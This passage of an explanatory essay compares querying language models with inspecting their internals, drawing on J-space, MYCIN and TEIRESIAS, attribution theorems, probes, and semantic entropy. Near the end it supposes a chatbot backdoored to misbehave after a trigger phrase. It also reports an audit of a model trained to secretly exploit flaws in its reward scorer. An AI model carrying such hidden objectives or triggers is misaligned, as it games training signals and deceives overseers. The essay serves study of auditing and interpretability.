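where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at position $t$ and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's own output step gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to bring about. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model *could* mention, rather than what it is about to say in one context. The team calls the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can rebuild its J-space component.

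In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it wrote "Soccer", the lens ranked "Soccer" highly. When the team replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model named rugby instead.

To test whether J-space matters more than what lies outside it, the researchers split the vectors for many concepts into the part inside J-space and the part outside. The inside part made up only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering J-space in later layers, the 5% fell to zero.

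The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so some connection between the lens and the model's words was inevitable. The comparison with the part outside the lens is more informative, because that part encodes the same concept but hardly affects the model's report. The lens can miss concepts that take several words, because it assigns directions only to single tokens. The main results also come from Anthropic's study of its own models.

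If the results hold, a model can't report most of what it computes, which would help explain the answer about carrying the 1. Anthropic says in its summary that J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. A model asked for the mayor's birthday may therefore be unable to report how the recall went, though a signal that her name is unfamiliar could still reach J-space. Researchers could check whether it does by measuring how much of the unknown-name features that Ferrando's team found in Gemma lies in J-space.

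## What does access to the model's internals add to querying it from outside?

A chatbot's account of how it added two numbers can differ from what it computed. Some older AI programs couldn't have this problem, because people had written the programs' knowledge as rules, and an explanation was a printout of the rules the program had used. These programs show how much one can learn from internals that anyone can read.

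### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which antibiotic to give. One of its rules is that if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule gives this evidence a strength of 0.8, where 1 is certainty.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules with conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. If it had not yet determined whether a condition held, it made that a new goal and tried other rules or asked the doctor. It kept a tree of every goal and which rules had succeeded or failed.

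*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) shows a session in which MYCIN displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is working on. MYCIN has already established the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, so if the infection did not start in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one step up the tree, to the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor can also move down the tree by typing HOW. When he asks how MYCIN established the use of oxygen, it cites another rule, and when he asks about the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question he answered.

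MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. It looked up the rules that would have produced that conclusion and showed what had prevented them from applying.

All this was fairly easy to program, because every rule combined a few of 60 building blocks, each with a template for turning it into English. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, reports that the feature began as a debugging command that printed the current rule in computer code.

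### Finding a missing rule

With the same record, an expert could find out what MYCIN lacked. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, a program that guided a medical expert through MYCIN's record of a case. In his example, MYCIN has named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as likely causes. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other organisms, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, are missing. They then proceed as follows:

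1. TEIRESIAS prints the rule that led to *Pseudomonas*. It applied partly because MYCIN did not know the organism's family.
2. The expert approves the rule but says that MYCIN should have concluded that the family was Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS prints two rules that could have led to this conclusion and marks the condition on which each failed.
4. The expert says that both rules are correct and neither should have applied, so a rule must be missing.
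5. The expert types one in. If the patient has a primary bloodstream infection and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there is strong evidence for Enterobacteriaceae.
6. TEIRESIAS adds the rule and runs the case again. *Pseudomonas* disappears, and both missing organisms appear.

Between steps 5 and 6, TEIRESIAS compared the new rule with the existing ones. Among the rules about the family, most of those with conditions on the infection and the site also had one on how the organism had entered the body. TEIRESIAS proposed adding such a condition to the new rule, and the expert agreed.

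A search of MYCIN's rules can find no match, whereas a ranking of training examples by influence always returns some examples. The search also showed that MYCIN lacked a rule that would conclude Enterobacteriaceae for this patient.

Davis had made the gap by deleting an existing rule, so he knew that a single rule would repair it. TEIRESIAS also needed an expert who could tell that the diagnosis was wrong and knew the right one. It learned what rules usually contain from the rules it already had, so it could not suggest a kind of condition that none of them used.

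### Checking every combination

An expert using TEIRESIAS starts from a mistake. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that looked for gaps without waiting for a mistake. It checked the rules of ONCOCIN, which advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on treatment, including drug doses. The program gathered all the rules that set the same dose, noted which conditions they used, and made a table of every combination of those conditions.

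For one drug, the rules used three conditions: whether blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Two of the eight possible combinations had no rule. In one, blood counts called for a lower dose in the first cycle of treatment, but it was not the first cycle after significant radiation. The checker wrote out the missing rule and left the dose blank for an expert to fill in. It also found two rules that gave different doses for the same combination.

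The gaps that the checker found were real, unlike the one that Davis planted. While the team was building ONCOCIN, regular runs turned up rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. They also turned up false alarms, because a full table can include combinations that make no sense, such as pregnant men in a medical program. An expert therefore had to review the results.

The table also covers only conditions and values that already appear in a rule. The treatment cycle number could be any whole number, but only 1 appeared in the rules, so the table distinguished only "1" and "other". If the right dose changed again at cycle 6, the checker would have found nothing missing. The bank with no column for app debts had the same problem. Size is another limit, since each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the table.

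### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Reading every rule in a program doesn't show why the rules are right. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout describes a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in too high a dose. If the calcium in a patient's blood was above a certain level, the program applied a reduction factor of 0.75. It could translate this step into English but could not give the reason for it. The reason is that high calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. The programmer needed that fact to write the program but could leave it out of the code, because the program would run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

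Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, ran into the same problem when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule is not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but none of the rules included this reason. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, which could determine the question it asked first.

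Swartout's solution was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the digitalis advisor. XPLAIN started from facts about the heart and from general principles, such as giving less of a drug when a patient has a condition that makes its harmful effects worse. It recorded how each step of the advisor followed from these facts and principles, and used that record to justify the advisor's actions.

For a neural network, the closest thing to such a record is its training data and the history of its training run. The weights result from these but do not contain them, so even someone who could read a network as easily as MYCIN's rules would need other evidence to show where its knowledge came from or whether it is true.

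### The same outputs from different computations

People can read a network's weights too, and this can settle some questions that no number of queries could. Suppose a bank scores an applicant's debts as $a$ and her income as $b$, and uses the larger of the two as her risk score. Write $\mathrm{relu}(u)$ for a unit that outputs $u$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two small networks could compute the risk score as

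$$a + \mathrm{relu}(b-a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad b + \mathrm{relu}(a-b).$$

If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 5, the first network gives 3 + 2 and the second gives 5 + 0. They also agree on every other input, so no query can distinguish them, but anyone who inspects their weights can see the difference immediately. In the earlier example of two features that always match, the three functions agreed only on the training data, so a query at (1,0) distinguished them.

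Both networks give the applicant the same result whatever her details are, so the difference between them doesn't affect her. It matters to someone who wants to change the network, because deleting the ReLU unit makes the first network return the debt score and the second return the income score.

The more serious limit of querying in practice is that nobody can try every input. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves only after a particular five-word phrase, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are about $3\times10^{23}$ such phrases, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years. The mechanism that detects the phrase must be somewhere in the weights, though it may still be hard to find.

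Two networks can also have different weights and compute the same function. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. So does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. A large weight is therefore not a reliable sign that a unit is important.

The biggest difference from MYCIN is that a neural network's parts don't come with names. MYCIN had an entry called CATEGORY for an organism's family, and TEIRESIAS could list every rule that set it. In a network, someone first has to work out what an activation represents, using tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe can also miss information that the network holds in a form the probe can't read, whereas TEIRESIAS failed to find a rule for a conclusion only when none existed.

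### Scores that hide the model's behaviour

An explanation method can have full access to the model's internals and still discard the information the user wanted. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP, which needs only queries, and Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's gradients, both have these properties.

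A simple example shows what can go wrong with these properties, though they sound desirable. Suppose debt is the only feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. The applicant has a debt of 1, and the baseline is 0. The table gives the risk scores from two models.

| Debt | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for both models. But if the applicant pays off a tenth of her debt, her risk falls under model A and rises under model B. Integrated Gradients measures the slope all the way from 0 to 1, but then averages it into a number that two queries would have given.

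By the main theorem, this can happen with any such method and any network flexible enough to bend in a few places. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some network has both. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with debt. If their rule is guaranteed to recognize a rising model at least 80% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognize a falling one more than 20% of the time. They could do as well by ignoring the scores and answering "rising" at random 80% of the time.

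A feature with a Shapley value of zero may still matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded an eligibility rule had no effect on survival because its Shapley values were close to zero, but values near zero don't justify that conclusion.

The plain gradient does better only at showing what happens if a feature changes by a tiny amount. At a debt of 1, the slope is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, which correctly distinguishes them. But the slope can mislead about bigger changes. Under model B, the applicant's risk is below its current level once her debt falls below 0.25, which the slope at 1 doesn't show.

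The theorem is about the worst case, and the methods may do better on networks trained on real data. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well the methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could beat them on simple tabular data. On images, no method did much better than chance, but each feature was a single pixel, and people usually read heatmaps by region.

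To get the right answers, the team made 20 copies of each input, shifted one feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them. These 20 queries were enough to answer a question that a method with access to the gradients often got wrong. The team recommends starting with a precise question and querying the model directly. This doesn't help someone who has no question yet, and it takes many more queries if the question is about combinations of many features.

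*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring groups of features, rather than individual ones, can work. This suggests that giving each feature its own score is part of the problem, whether or not the method can access the model's internals.

### Knowledge that the outputs don't show

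Gradients and activations can also support other kinds of tests, and for factual knowledge there is a direct comparison between reading internals and reading outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure how well a model knows a fact by whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ and a scoring method $S$,

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q, \text{right}) > S(q, \text{wrong})}{\text{number of pairs}},$$

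where each pair consists of one right and one wrong answer. They call knowledge hidden if a score based on the model's internals ranks the answers better than any score based on its outputs.

They compared a probe with scores based on the model's output probabilities. The probe reads the model's activations after the model has processed the question and the answer. One of the scores is the probability that the model would write the answer. Another is the probability that the model replies "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct.

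The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
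| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so it orders all eight pairs of right and wrong answers correctly. Someone who only asked Gemma the question would nearly always get the wrong answer "BMW".

The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe ranked answers better than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than the best output-based score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama 3 8B, mainly because asking Llama whether an answer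 was true worked nearly as well as the probe.

Familiarity with the subject can't explain this result. A signal that the model knows the name "Volvo B58" would be the same for all six answers, so it couldn't rank them. This makes the test stricter than most of the earlier ones, which compared answers to different questions.

The comparison still favours the probe in one way, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions with answers marked correct or wrong, while the output-based scores had no training. For most of these questions, the correct example was the model's own most likely answer, and the wrong one was a more random sample. The probe could therefore do somewhat better just by scoring standard-looking answers higher, since reference answers usually look standard. A classifier trained on the same examples but given only the text or the output probabilities would show how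 much of the advantage comes from the activations.

On 9% of the questions, the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. A tester who only queried the model would record a knowledge gap in these cases, even though the model has information that favours the right answer.

The practical gain was small, however. When the team used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, it was right 23.7% of the time on average, compared with 22.3% for the most probable sample and 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. For Gemma, which had the largest gap, the probe beat the most probable sample by only half a point. Adding the missing right answers to the list raised the probe's average to 32.0%, but this requires knowing those answers in advance. The team's main table of accuracies also leaves out the probability of "True", which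 was the best output-based score for ranking.

The models' internals held more information than their outputs, but much of it was hard to use. The study covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, because sampling and marking so many answers takes a lot of resources. A well-ranked answer shows that the model has information about the fact, but not which documents that information came from.

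### Asking repeatedly or reading once

To detect a false answer without access to the internals, one can ask the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, group the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Warsaw" and "She was born in Warsaw" count as the same. If $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

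$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

If all ten answers to a question about a scientist's birthplace mean Warsaw, the entropy is 0. If five mean Warsaw, three Kraków and two Łódź, it is about 1.03, and the answers are more likely to be guesses. This simple version needs only the text of the answers.

Entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. If the model names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0. Probes also had trouble with errors like this, so reading the internals doesn't easily solve the problem.

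Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, combined the two approaches by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations for a single answer. The trained probe doesn't need repeated sampling, and training it doesn't require anyone to mark answers as right or wrong. On kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on, it tended to work better than a probe trained directly on right and wrong answers. Computing the entropy from repeated samples was generally still more accurate, so access to the internals mainly adds speed in this case.

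### An audit with different kinds of access

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested the value of access on a harder problem. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

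This is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't show that the *weights* made the difference. The three successful teams also had the training data, and searching it can turn up documents that describe the flaws the model exploits. Separating the two effects would require one team with the weights but no data and another with the data but no weights. With only four teams, the result could also reflect differences in skill or luck.

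In the audit, the teams were looking for something the researchers had put into the model. When a fact is missing from the training data, there is no document or objective to find. The teams' success is therefore encouraging for someone who suspects a planted behaviour, but it gives little evidence about whether the same tools would find a missing fact.

### Who can look at what

Most people have much less access than the researchers in these studies. The table lists the usual levels.

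| Access | Typical case | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Most commercial chatbots | Editing prompts, repeated questions, self-explanations |
| Text and some output probabilities | Some paid programming interfaces | Scoring answers by probability |
| Weights | Llama, Gemma and Qwen models | Probes, gradients, sparse autoencoders |
| Weights and training data | OLMo models | Counting facts, searching the text, tracing answers |

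Developers have every level of access to their own models. Outsiders can rarely check claims about the activations or training data of the most widely used models, so they often have to rely on the developer's own report.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, asks for the names of large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. For licensed and private collections, a general description is mostly enough. Companies don't have to list individual documents or publish the text itself, so a summary could show that a company had scraped a regional newspaper's website, but not whether the article with the village mayor's birthday was in the training text or had been filtered out.
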